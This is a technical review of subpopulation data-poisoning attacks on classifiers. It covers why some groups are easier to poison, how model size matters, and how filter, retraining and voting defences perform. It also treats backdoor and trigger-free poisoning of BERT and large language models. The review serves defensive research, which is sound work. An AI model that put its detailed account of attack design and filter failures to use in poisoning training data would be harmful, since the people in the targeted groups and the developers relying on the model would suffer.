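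Finding the best target model is an unsolved problem. Rose and colleagues used label flipping to generate models that misclassified between 50% and 100% of the group, in steps of 5 percentage points, and preferred those with the lowest loss on the clean data. They then attacked each group in three rounds. In the first, they used Suya and colleagues' method with these targets and stopped once the model misclassified half of the group. In the second, they repeated the method with the poisoned models from the first round as targets. In the third, they tried the KKT attack with both sets of targets.

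The first round produced the smallest successful attack for 8,581 of the 12,317 artificial groups, and the second did for the other 3,736. On UCI Adult, the first round did so 2,733 times and the second only three times, a difference that Rose and colleagues couldn't explain. The KKT attack never produced the smallest successful attack. Rose and colleagues ran it only with fewer points than Suya and colleagues' method had needed, so this shows that it never improved on that method at the sizes they tried, but not how close it came.

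In most cases, the attack used close to the smallest lower bound among the target models tried. Choosing the poisoned points more cleverly would therefore reduce that number only slightly, while a better target model might reduce it a lot. The lower bounds apply only to particular target models, so they don't guarantee that a group is safe from smaller attacks. Rose and colleagues' measurements of attack difficulty are therefore upper estimates, and the true minimum for some groups could be much lower.

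## Why some groups are easier to poison than others

With the same dataset and the same attack method, attacking one group can take many times more poisoned points than attacking another. Rose and colleagues investigated why by attacking a linear SVM on thousands of groups. For each group, they measured attack difficulty as the number of poisoned points needed to make the model misclassify half of the group, divided by the size of the clean training set. Gupta and colleagues varied the model as well as the group. Much of the two papers' apparent disagreement about whether small groups are easy to attack disappears when their measurements are put in the same units.

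### Groups on a plane

Rose and colleagues started with artificial datasets that they could plot, each made up of two clouds of points on a plane, one for each class. They generated ten datasets for each combination of 13 distances between the clouds and 11 levels of label noise (the share of points with random labels), or 1,430 datasets. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and took the negative-class members of each cluster as a group. The clean model already got at least half the points wrong in 9,591 of the resulting 21,908 groups, which left 12,317 groups to attack.

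When the classes overlapped or the labels were noisy, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one poorly separated dataset, the hardest group shown needed 70 poisoned points against 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, even the easiest group shown needed just over 5%, and the hardest needed just under 36%.

When the classes overlap, no straight line separates them well, so moving the line adds few errors on the clean data, because some clean points end up on the wrong side but others end up on the right one. When the classes are far apart, the clean data hold the line in place much more firmly, and how hard the attack is depends on where the group is. Across all the datasets, most groups were easy to attack when the clean model's accuracy was 70% or less, while difficulty varied widely above that.

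The interactive web page for an earlier version of this work, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), shows that a group's position within its class affects how easy it is to attack. A group at the edge of its class was easy to attack even though the clean model separated the classes well. A group in the middle of its class needed more than 800 poisoned points, because the surrounding points kept the model's decision boundary away from it.

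### The nearest model that fails on the group

Rose and colleagues compared four possible predictors of attack difficulty: the group's size, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and a quantity they call the model loss difference. Only the last had a strong correlation with difficulty. For a group G, it is

$$\min_{\theta \text{ fails on } G} L(\theta; D) - L(\theta_c; D),$$

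where θ_c is the clean model and L is the loss on the clean training set D. A model "fails" here if it misclassifies at least half of the group. In practice the minimum covers only the models that Rose and colleagues generated by label flipping, so a better one might exist.

Suppose two groups of 30 points belong to the same class and are equally far from the boundary. One is at the end of the class, where the boundary can tilt across it without affecting other points. The other is in the middle, where any boundary that misclassifies it also misclassifies 200 of its neighbours. An SVM's hinge loss on a point is max(0, 1 − m), where m is positive on the correct side of the boundary and grows with distance from it. If m falls from 2 to −0.5 for every point that changes sides, the loss rises from 0 to 1.5 on each of 30 points in the first case and 230 in the second.

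The loss difference is therefore 45 for the group at the end and 345 for the group in the middle. Suya and colleagues' lower bound divides this difference by the most that one poisoned point can contribute. If that maximum is 3, the attacker needs at least 15 points to reach the failing model for the end group and 115 for the middle one.

None of the other predictors would distinguish these groups. Both have 30 members and a clean accuracy of 100%. Their clean loss is also the same, because hinge loss is zero for every point with m of at least 1. Rose and colleagues show a similar pair in their artificial data. Both groups have perfect clean accuracy and are about the same size and distance from the boundary, but one needed twice as many poisoned points as the other.

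The correlation is partly a check that the attack works as expected. The attack steers training towards the same kind of target models that Rose and colleagues use to calculate the loss difference, and the theory behind the attack already links that difference to the number of points needed. The correlation would be stronger evidence if an attack that didn't use target models ranked the groups in the same order.

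Clean accuracy may also be more useful to a developer than these results suggest. An attacker needs no poison for the groups that Rose and colleagues excluded, which were 44% of the artificial ones, and a developer can find those groups by measuring clean accuracy alone.

### Income groups and ambient positivity

On UCI Adult, Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups of low earners with matching features, after removing 1,602 that needed no poison. Attack difficulty again varied widely, and the loss difference was again the only strong predictor. But the groups overlap, so they provide much less independent evidence than 2,736 separate groups would. For example, a divorced clerk belongs to the divorced group, the clerical group and the group of divorced clerks.

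According to *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, the attack on people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned points, while the attack on divorced craft and repair workers took 281. Those are about 9.5% and 1.8% of the training set. The clean model classified both groups perfectly, but the never-married group is presumably much larger, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effects of size and position.

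The loss difference is also hard to translate into a description of who is at risk. Rose and colleagues tried a property that is easier to describe, which they call ambient positivity. It is the share of high earners among everyone who matches the group's features, including the high earners they had left out. If 400 people match and 100 of them earn more than $50,000, the ambient positivity is 0.25.

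Among selected groups that had perfect clean accuracy and made up 1–2% of the training set, attacks tended to be easier when ambient positivity, the share of high earners in the group's region of the data, was higher. These high earners are honest examples that already have the label the attacker wants for the group. A model that labels everyone in the region a high earner gets the low earners wrong but the high earners right, which reduces the loss difference.

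Ambient positivity explains only part of the variation, since attack difficulty still varied a lot among similar groups whose ambient positivity was between 0.2 and 0.3. Rose and colleagues also compare two groups of women in clerical jobs that differ only in the dataset's relationship category, which gives no obvious reason to expect one to be harder to attack. Attack difficulty was 0.07 (roughly 1,100 poisoned points) for those marked "not in family" and 0.02 (roughly 310) for those marked "unmarried". The web page describes what appears to be the same pair and says they make up 1.3% and 1.1% of the training set. If it is the same pair, the attacker would need about 5.4 poisoned points per member of the first group and 1.8 per member of the second.

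### Larger models suffer more damage

Gupta and colleagues used 63 groups from UCI Adult, 32 from CivilComments and a few from CelebA. They trained logistic regression and networks of several sizes on UCI Adult, four small versions of BERT on CivilComments, and three image networks with 11, 26 and 45 million parameters on CelebA. The table shows how much greater the target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest, averaged over groups.

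| Dataset | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 82% more | 89% more |
| CivilComments | 27% more | 45% more |
| CelebA | no difference | 22% more |

These are relative increases. If the smallest model lost 20 percentage points of accuracy on a group, 89% more would be about 38 points.

Larger models often start with higher accuracy and so have more accuracy to lose, but this doesn't fully explain the result. Gupta and colleagues found that larger models also tended to end up with lower accuracy after poisoning, though with many exceptions. At α = 2, DistilBERT, the largest text model, was less accurate than BERT Tiny, the smallest, on 21 of the 32 CivilComments groups. On CelebA, the largest model was less accurate than the smallest on six of eight groups. If model size made no difference and each group were an independent coin toss, the larger model would still do worse on at least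 21 of 32 groups about 5.5% of the time.

The loss difference may explain this tendency. Gupta and colleagues' test with clumps of points showed that a flexible model can bend its boundary to fit one group without affecting its neighbours. In the example with 30 points and 200 neighbours, this would lower the loss difference from 345 towards 45. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure the loss difference, so this explanation is untested for their models.

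Model size mattered most for groups of medium size. Gupta and colleagues describe three bands, without giving exact boundaries:

- **Small groups** resisted the attack in every model, even at high poisoning rates.
- **Medium groups** depended heavily on the model. For 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, damage at α = 2 was 2% with BERT Tiny and 82% with BERT Medium.
- **Large groups** suffered heavy damage in every model. At high poisoning rates, damage differed between models by only 2 percentage points in CivilComments and 1 in CelebA.

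The group of 314 is an extreme example, but test-set noise can't explain it, because the group has about 156 test comments if it is as common in the test data as in the training data. Average damage across the four models was 48%, so the other two models must have averaged about 54%. Damage didn't keep rising with model size. No model lost more accuracy on this group than BERT Medium, although DistilBERT is larger.

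In CivilComments, at least, differences in toxicity distort the comparison between small and large groups. Each group contains only toxic or only non-toxic comments. The five smallest groups that Gupta and colleagues tested are all toxic, and the nine largest are all non-toxic. Toxic comments are the rarer class for every topic, and classifiers often do worse on a rare class. If the clean model recognises only 40% of a group's toxic comments, target damage can't exceed 40%. Comparing two non-toxic groups is fairer. Average damage was 48% for the group of 314 comments about Buddhists and 79% for a group of 5,541 about other religions, which still supports an effect of size.

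The results for the smallest CelebA groups are less certain because Gupta and colleagues accepted groups with as few as ten test images. In a group of ten, one changed prediction shifts the measured damage by 10 percentage points.

### Are small groups easy targets?

According to the theorem about locally dependent learners, the group with the fewest training examples is the cheapest to attack. Rose and colleagues found no strong correlation between size and difficulty, and Gupta and colleagues found small groups the hardest to damage. These results come from very different set-ups:

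| | Theorem | Rose and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Number of points needed | Number of points needed, divided by the training set | Damage at a fixed α |
| Learner | Gives each group its majority label | Linear SVM | Mostly neural networks |
| Groups | Separate by assumption | Clusters and combinations of features | Combinations of annotations |
| Attack | Adds flipped copies | Adds points with any input and label | Changes existing labels |

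The two experimental papers conflict mostly because they use different measures. Suppose an attack needs 200 poisoned points to succeed against either a group of 50 or a group of 500. The attack difficulty is the same for both, so size appears irrelevant. But the small group requires α = 4 and the large one only α = 0.4. An attacker who uses α = 2 for both adds 100 points to the small group, which is too few, and 1,000 to the large one, which is more than enough. At a fixed α, the small group therefore looks far harder to attack.

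If the number of poisoned points needed hardly depends on a group's size, then the poisoning rate needed must fall as groups grow. The results of Rose and colleagues therefore point in the same direction as those of Gupta and colleagues, though they aren't exactly equivalent, because size can have a moderate effect even when the correlation is weak.

Both still conflict with the theorem, which implies that every group whose members share one true label needs a poisoning rate of about 1. The likely reason is that real models also learn from a group's neighbours. Suppose an attacker needs one poisoned point for each clean member, plus 100 more to overcome the neighbours' influence:

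| Clean members | Points needed | α needed | Result at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 6 | Attack fails |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | Attack just succeeds |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 | Attack succeeds |

Suppose a more flexible model reduces the number of extra points needed from 100 to 10. At α = 2, the attack then works on any group with at least ten members. It fails on groups below ten in both models, works on groups above 100 in both, and works on those in between only in the more flexible one. This is the same pattern as the three bands. The theorem describes the case where no extra points are needed, so the smallest group takes the fewest points to attack. In real data, the number of extra points also varies with the group's position, so a small group in the middle of its class can need more points than a larger one at the edge. That could explain why Rose and colleagues found no clear relationship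 with size.

How easily a group can be poisoned also depends on how the attacker defines it. Clustering produces compact groups, while people or comments that share an annotation may be scattered across the model's internal representation, each surrounded by members of other groups. Jagielski and colleagues' most dramatic result came from a cluster with only 47 training members. Gupta and colleagues call attacks on small groups infeasible, but only when annotations define the groups, and the cluster result suggests that this restriction is necessary.

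No experiment in these papers compares clusters and annotated groups of equal size in the same model, so the separate effects of size and compactness remain unclear. It is safer for developers to assume that an attack on a small group may take few poisoned points in total, even if it needs a high poisoning rate. The attack on the 47-member cluster, for example, took only 78 poisoned points.

### Does the effect of model size extend to large language models?

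The text models that Gupta and colleagues tested are all smaller than standard BERT, which has 110 million parameters. Current language models have billions. Researchers have tested poisoning on models that large, but mostly with other kinds of attack, and the results are mixed.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning on average, although the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. *PoisonBench* (2024) ran backdoor tests on six model families and found no common pattern in the effect of model size. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but more robust in the Yi-1.5 family.

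*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack closest to subpopulation poisoning. The attacker uses no trigger, but picks a type of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and adds training examples whose answers mention a chosen name, place, animal or year. The model then inserts similar mentions when a user asks for that kind of text. With ten poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, the most effective version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in 11 of 12 models.

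Sun and colleagues report no consistent relationship between model size and attack success from 2 to 32 billion parameters, though their figures don't rule one out. Average success in the Qwen-2 family was 30% at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 48% at 32 billion. In Gemma-2, it fell slightly from 38% at 2 billion to 36% at 9 billion. The design of the poison had a clearer effect. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate.

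This attack is easier than poisoning an ordinary group because the clean fine-tuning data contain no examples of the target task to counteract the poison. Similarly, in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main experiment, no honest participant had pictures of green cars. The attack also adds unwanted content instead of making the model give wrong answers.

The same difference limits how far backdoor results apply to groups. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A backdoor trigger should rarely appear in clean documents, so adding more of them need not counteract the poison. But a larger dataset contains more clean examples of a natural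 group, so the number of poisoned points needed would probably increase too.

Model size can also have different effects at different poisoning levels. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much random poison worsened language models' predictions on clean text. The relative damage was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data. Both C and a were higher in larger models at a comparable stage of training. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a makes the damage shrink faster as ε approaches zero. If the same formula holds at very low rates, heavy poisoning could damage larger models more than smaller ones, and light poisoning could damage them less. These results are for overall performance, so they give little direct evidence about damage to a chosen group.

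Larger models may well be more vulnerable to subpopulation attacks, but the direct evidence comes from small models. None of these experiments on models with billions of parameters measured how much the error rate rose on a naturally occurring group that also had clean examples in the training data.

### Predicting vulnerability from clean models

A developer would prefer to find vulnerable groups without attacking each one. The loss difference only partly helps, because calculating it requires models that fail on the group, and Rose and colleagues made those by flipping labels.

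Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, developed ways to predict, with less computation, how vulnerable a single image is to attack. They first showed that attack success varies widely between targets. The Witches' Brew attack succeeded in 79% of attempts overall on 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10. It succeeded every time for 59% of the pairings of a picture with a wrong class, but in fewer than 40% of attempts for another 17%.

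Their simplest predictor is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). The developer trains M clean models from different random starting points, checks each after every one of N passes through the data, and calculates how often the prediction for an image x with label y is correct:

$$\mathrm{EPA}(x) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x)=y\}$$

If a model's prediction for an input keeps changing during clean training, a small amount of poison may be enough to change it again. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 images with the lowest EPA and 47% of the time on the 50 with the highest.

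The clean model's final confidence could not replace EPA as a predictor of attack success. In one test, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a set of high-EPA images, for which the model's average confidence was 99.85%. On images with lower EPA, it succeeded 91% of the time, even though average confidence was higher, at 99.99%. Similarly, clean accuracy and clean loss don't predict how hard a group is to attack. All three measures are based on the model's final output, which doesn't show how easily training could have led to a different answer.

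EPA is much less useful for images between the extremes. In a random sample of 200 aeroplanes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for Witches' Brew, but −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, EPA failed altogether, and the images with the lowest EPA were sometimes the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

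They also propose a measure called poisoning distance, which is closer to the loss difference. They calculate a clean model's gradient toward a chosen wrong answer and find the shortest step in that direction that changes the prediction. A short step means that a failing model is near the clean one. Unlike the loss difference, poisoning distance doesn't account for how badly the new model would fit the clean data, so they also calculate a lower bound on the amount of poison needed, which does. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they compared the wrong answers that were easiest and hardest to induce. Each measure ranked the two correctly for eight classes.

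Nobody appears to have tested these predictors on groups. One could average EPA over a group's members, but the average wouldn't show whether the same poisoned points affect them all. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments with dog photographs, one poisoned image did far more damage to sets of similar pictures than to random sets. Two groups could therefore have the same average EPA even if the same poisoned points would make every member of one group fail, while the other group would require separate points for almost every member.

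## Tests of defences that filter or retrain

A developer who can't predict which groups are vulnerable may still be able to find and delete the poison before training the final model. Jagielski and colleagues tested four existing filters against label flipping. Two were designed for availability attacks and use each example's loss or gradient. The other two were designed for backdoors and use the network's internal representation. Some filters reduced the damage a lot for some groups but did nothing for others.

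### Filtering by loss and by gradient

TRIM deletes training examples that the model fits badly. If the training set has n examples and m of them are poisoned, it works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Calculate the loss of every example.
3. Keep the n − m examples with the lowest loss and retrain on those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, scoring all n examples each time, until the selection stops changing.

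*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) proposes almost the same procedure under the name ITLM. Jagielski and colleagues, who spell the acronym ILTM, treat the two as one method.

SEVER filters examples by their gradients instead. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sever* that outliers can only change a model much if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. SEVER trains a model, subtracts the average gradient from each example's gradient, and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It scores each example by the square of its difference's length along that direction. It then deletes some of the highest-scoring examples, retrains, and repeats until it finds nothing more to delete.

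SEVER's proof covers only the average loss over all inputs. In a spam-filtering test with 1% of the data corrupted, SEVER had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for other filters and 3% without any corruption. That is a good result against an availability attack, but the increase of 4.4 percentage points over the uncorrupted error is large enough to include complete failure on a group that makes up 4% of the mail.

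### When honest points look like the poison

Jagielski and colleagues use a small artificial dataset to show how these filters can make an attack worse. The dataset has three groups of 20 points, and the attacker adds 30 wrongly labelled points to one of them. Logistic regression then becomes biased towards the wrong label in that group. TRIM deletes the group's correctly labelled points because they now have the higher loss, and the retrained model is even more wrong.

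A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model fits the other two groups almost perfectly and gives every point in the poisoned group the same probabilities. The group has 20 clean points with the right label and 30 poisoned points with the wrong one, so the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right label and 0.6 to the wrong one. The loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 on each clean point and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 on each poisoned point. TRIM deletes the 30 points with the highest loss, which are all 20 clean points in the group and 10 of the poisoned ones. All 20 points left in the group have the wrong label.

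With only 10 poisoned points, the same calculation gives a loss of 1.10 on the poisoned points and 0.41 on the honest ones, so TRIM deletes the 10 poisoned points and no honest ones. In this simplified model, TRIM therefore strengthens whichever label is more common in the group.

SEVER has the same problem. In logistic regression, the size of a point's gradient is proportional to the difference between its label and the predicted probability, which is 0.6 for the honest points and 0.4 for the poisoned ones. The two groups' gradients point in opposite directions and cancel overall, since 20 × 0.6 = 30 × 0.4. But each point's score is proportional to the square of its difference, which is 0.36 for an honest point and 0.16 for a poisoned one, so SEVER would also remove the honest points first. Jagielski and colleagues report similar failures for it.

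### Results on faces and film reviews

The results on real data were better than this example suggests. Jagielski and colleagues attacked clusters of UTKFace photographs, using the VGG-16 model with only its last layer trained. The table shows target damage for the groups damaged most without a defence. Each average covers the four groups reported at that poisoning rate.

| Attack | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
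|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, group 1 | 48% | −2% | 17% |
| α = 2, group 2 | 31% | 6% | 17% |
| α = 2, group 3 | 29% | 19% | 18% |
| α = 2, group 4 | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| Average, α = 2 | 33% | 12% | 18% |
| Average, α = 1 | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Average, α = 0.5 | 13% | 2% | 5% |

TRIM completely undid the most damaging attack but didn't help the fourth group at all. Jagielski and colleagues reasonably conclude that both defences are inconsistent, but on average, at α = 2, TRIM removed almost two-thirds of the damage and SEVER almost half.

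These averages probably overstate how well the defences would work in practice. One reason is that Jagielski and colleagues told TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned points, to measure their best possible performance, whereas a real developer would have to guess. An attack on 40 faces at α = 2 adds 80 points, about 1.1% of the training set. A developer who deleted 5% of the set to be safe would lose at least 270 honest examples, even if the filter found all the poison. Assuming there were only 20 poisoned points would leave at least 60 in place.

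The other reason is that these groups were picked for their high damage, so retraining alone would probably have lowered the measured damage on average.

TRIM worked so well at α = 2, even though wrong labels outnumbered right ones by two to one, probably because this model doesn't follow the local majority closely. In a two-class task, if the model still classifies a face correctly, the right label has a lower loss than the wrong one. With target damage of 48%, the model probably still classified about half of the group correctly, so TRIM had many correctly classified clean examples to start from. If so, TRIM should be least useful against attacks that succeed almost completely. The table doesn't show that pattern, but none of these attacks came close to complete success.

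The film reviews were harder to protect. At α = 2, TRIM didn't reduce the damage to the small version of BERT, and it reduced the damage to the fine-tuned version by only about 8%.

### Filters designed for backdoors

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both compare examples that have the same label. This might seem to avoid TRIM's problem, because wrongly labelled members of a group are a small minority of all the examples with their label, even when they outnumber the group's correctly labelled members.

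Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, records the activations of a network's last hidden layer for every training example and uses them to divide each class into two clusters. In a backdoored class, the smaller cluster often contains the poisoned examples, because the network classifies those by their trigger and the others by their normal features.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the spectral signatures defence. For each class, the developer subtracts the average representation from each example's and finds the direction in which the results vary most. As in SEVER, an example's outlier score is its squared distance along this direction. The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned points, and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, this removed many or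 all of the backdoored images in most tests.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poisoned examples are far enough from the clean ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, μ_D and μ_W the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and σ an upper limit on the standard deviation of both sets in every direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

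If 5% of a class is poisoned, the proof requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart. In the UTKFace attack at α = 1, about 40 poisoned faces join a class of perhaps 3,500, so ε is about 1.1% and the required distance is about 23σ. The method can still work at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A subpopulation attack also has no trigger for the network to learn, so the direction of greatest variation in a class of faces may well be age or lighting rather than the poisoning.

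Jagielski and colleagues tested both filters on the most damaged group in each of two datasets. They used α = 1 for UTKFace, and α = 2 with a fine-tuned BERT model for IMDB.

| Dataset and filter | Poison found | Training data deleted | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 3.8% |
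| UTKFace, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| IMDB, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% | 47.7% | 1.3% |
| IMDB, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 0.6% |

Spectral signatures did slightly worse than chance on the film reviews, since deleting 15% of the data at random would remove about 15% of the poison. They did better on the faces, where they removed 45% of the poison, but the damage didn't fall. The measured damage rose from 22.2% to 29.0%, though the increase could come from only two or three faces.

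On UTKFace, activation clustering deleted about 1,800 images, of which about 40 were poisoned. The final training set contained no poison, but the model still did 18.8 percentage points worse on the group than a model trained on the full clean dataset. Unless the gap is due to chance, it must come from the deletion of clean images. The filter may have removed many of the group's members, since they resemble the poisoned images, but the paper doesn't report which images it deleted.

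### Training that protects rare groups can amplify poison

Standard training often gives poor results on rare groups, so some developers use group-robust training, which gives more weight to examples with a high loss rather than filtering them out. This suits developers who have no group annotations, because a high loss is often a sign that an example belongs to a rare group, though it can also be a sign of a wrong label.

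Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested what happens when the training data contain both. Their main method was Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one model, adds many copies of the examples that model misclassifies, and trains a second model on the enlarged dataset. They used Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Land birds on land make up almost three-quarters of the images, and water birds on land only about 1%.

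The subpopulation attack added pictures of land birds on land, labelled "water bird", equal to 2% of the training set. JTT selected for copying 98.2% of the poisoned images, 94.6% of the images of water birds on land, and 4.8% of the images in the common groups. Target damage was 31.4%, compared with 0.8% when the researchers stopped JTT from copying the poisoned images.

The poisoning rate explains most of this. With about 100 poisoned images and 3,500 honest land birds on land, α was about 0.03, which is far too low for ordinary label flipping to do much. JTT copied each selected image 100 times. If it selected 4.8% of the honest land birds on land, the copying raised α to about 0.5.

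On CelebA, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also compared JTT with standard training at several amounts of poison. "Worst-group accuracy" is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

| Poison as a share of the data | Damage, standard training | Damage, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 43.3% | 82.2% |
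| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

With little poison, JTT is still worth using because it roughly doubles accuracy on the worst group and does little harm to the attacked group. At 2% poison, it loses almost all of this advantage.

The groups attacked in these experiments are among the largest in the data, unlike those in the usual subpopulation attack. On Waterbirds, overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 66.0%, which any developer would notice. The results are good evidence that group-robust training can amplify poison, but they don't show that an attacker could use this effect to harm a small group unnoticed.

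Reducing the amplification may not help either. In a backdoor test on Waterbirds, copying each selected image 20 times instead of 100 raised the attack's success rate from 20.4% to 66.6%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found this surprising and don't explain it.

### Can loss separate poison from rare examples?

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, methods based on loss can't pick out rare groups without picking out poison too. When there are two classes, a model that gives members of a group their correct label with average probability p gives mislabelled copies of them the wrong label with average probability 1 − p. Poison copied from the group that is easiest for the model to learn is therefore the hardest for it to learn. For example, if p is 0.95 for land birds on land and 0.3 for water birds on land, mislabelled copies of the land birds have an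 average probability of 0.05. A method that amplifies everything below 0.5 will amplify both the rare water birds and the poison.

But the theorem also implies that the poison is harder to fit than any honest group. This holds with high probability if the model's outputs don't vary too much. Under the same assumptions, a developer could delete the examples with the highest loss and amplify those just below them. However, an attacker can choose a harder group to copy. In a backdoor test on CelebA, poison made from blond women, a moderately hard group, still succeeded 91.2% of the time with JTT, compared with 97.7% for the easiest group.

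The theorem also assumes that the poison is too sparse to change the model's predictions. Dense poison in a small group can change them, and in the example with three groups, the first model gets the 20 honest points wrong. JTT would copy those points, and at 100 copies each they would heavily outnumber the 30 poisoned ones. Group-robust training might therefore protect a group in the situation where TRIM makes things worse, though nobody appears to have tested this. A developer would also have to know which situation applied, and couldn't tell from the labels alone, as the comparison of two worlds with identical data showed.

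### Filters can delete rare groups

Filters also mistake rare examples for poisoned ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc, which repeatedly deletes training examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. It eventually removed nearly all the poison, but also most of the images of water birds on land.

One test compared normal EPIc with a version that could not delete rare examples, to measure how much deleting them lowers worst-group accuracy. In the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 55.3% with normal EPIc and 59.1% with the protected version. This difference is small, given that each figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The difference was clearest in a backdoor attack on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with normal EPIc and 54.8% with the protected version. Overall accuracy was about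 94% in both cases, so it did not reveal this difference.

With EPIc, the subpopulation attack did almost no target damage (0.2%), but this is little evidence that EPIc is a good defence, because the attack would probably have failed anyway. On CelebA, the attack did at most 0.3% damage under standard training with no filter.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then combined the two approaches, using EPIc to flag suspicious examples so that JTT wouldn't copy them. In a backdoor test on Waterbirds, reducing the attack's success rate to below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. With perfect flags, worst-group accuracy stayed above 80% and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. The combination would therefore work if the developer could reliably identify the poison.

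### Guarantees from partition and vote

Another kind of defence limits how much each training example can affect the result, without having to identify poison as filters do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts and trains one classifier on each. The classifiers vote on every new input. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, decides which part the example goes into. The rule depends only on the example itself, so adding a poisoned example changes only one part.

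One poisoned point can therefore change at most one vote. If it moves a vote from the winning class to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same for up to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{votes for the winner} - \text{votes for the runner-up}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisoned points, or slightly fewer in some cases because of how the method breaks ties. For example, a vote of 40 to 10 can withstand 15 poisoned points. The guarantee can never exceed k/2.

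Relabelling an example counts as two changes because it removes one example and adds another, which may fall into a different part. Levine and Feizi's second version, for attackers who can only change labels, ignores labels when dividing the data, so each relabelled example affects only one vote. It also lets every classifier learn from all the inputs, without their labels.

The guarantee holds against any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, but rare groups get little from it. Suppose there are 50 classifiers, and a group's correct label differs from its neighbours' label. A classifier gets the group right if it has seen at least one member and wrong otherwise. Dividing the members at random gives these average results:

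| Clean members in the training set | Classifiers that have seen a member | Vote (right to wrong) | Poisoned points withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 17 to 33 | None, as the group fails without an attack |
| 40 | 28 | 28 to 22 | 3 |
| 60 | 35 | 35 to 15 | 10 |
| 300 | 50 | 50 to 0 | 25 |

This is optimistic, because a real classifier often needs more than one example. Using more classifiers raises the limit of k/2 but spreads the group's members more thinly among them. A rare group with the same label as its neighbours does much better, since classifiers that have never seen a member can still label the group correctly.

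Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show the same conflict for ordinary images. With 50 classifiers, overall accuracy was 70.2%, and at least half of the test images had a guarantee against nine added or removed training images. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee to five images. Label flipping on CIFAR-10 used an average of 121 poisoned points for the small network's five worst groups at α = 1, more than ten times what the guarantee covers. The vote might withstand more than its guarantee, but no one appears to have tested it against a subpopulation attack.

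The version for relabelling attacks gives much stronger guarantees. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0% and at least half of the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. Relabelling a group of 500 images at α = 1 changes 250 labels, so this is useful protection against the kind of attack Gupta and colleagues used. It doesn't cover attackers who add new examples, and the guarantees are weaker for images below the median, which could well include the rare groups.

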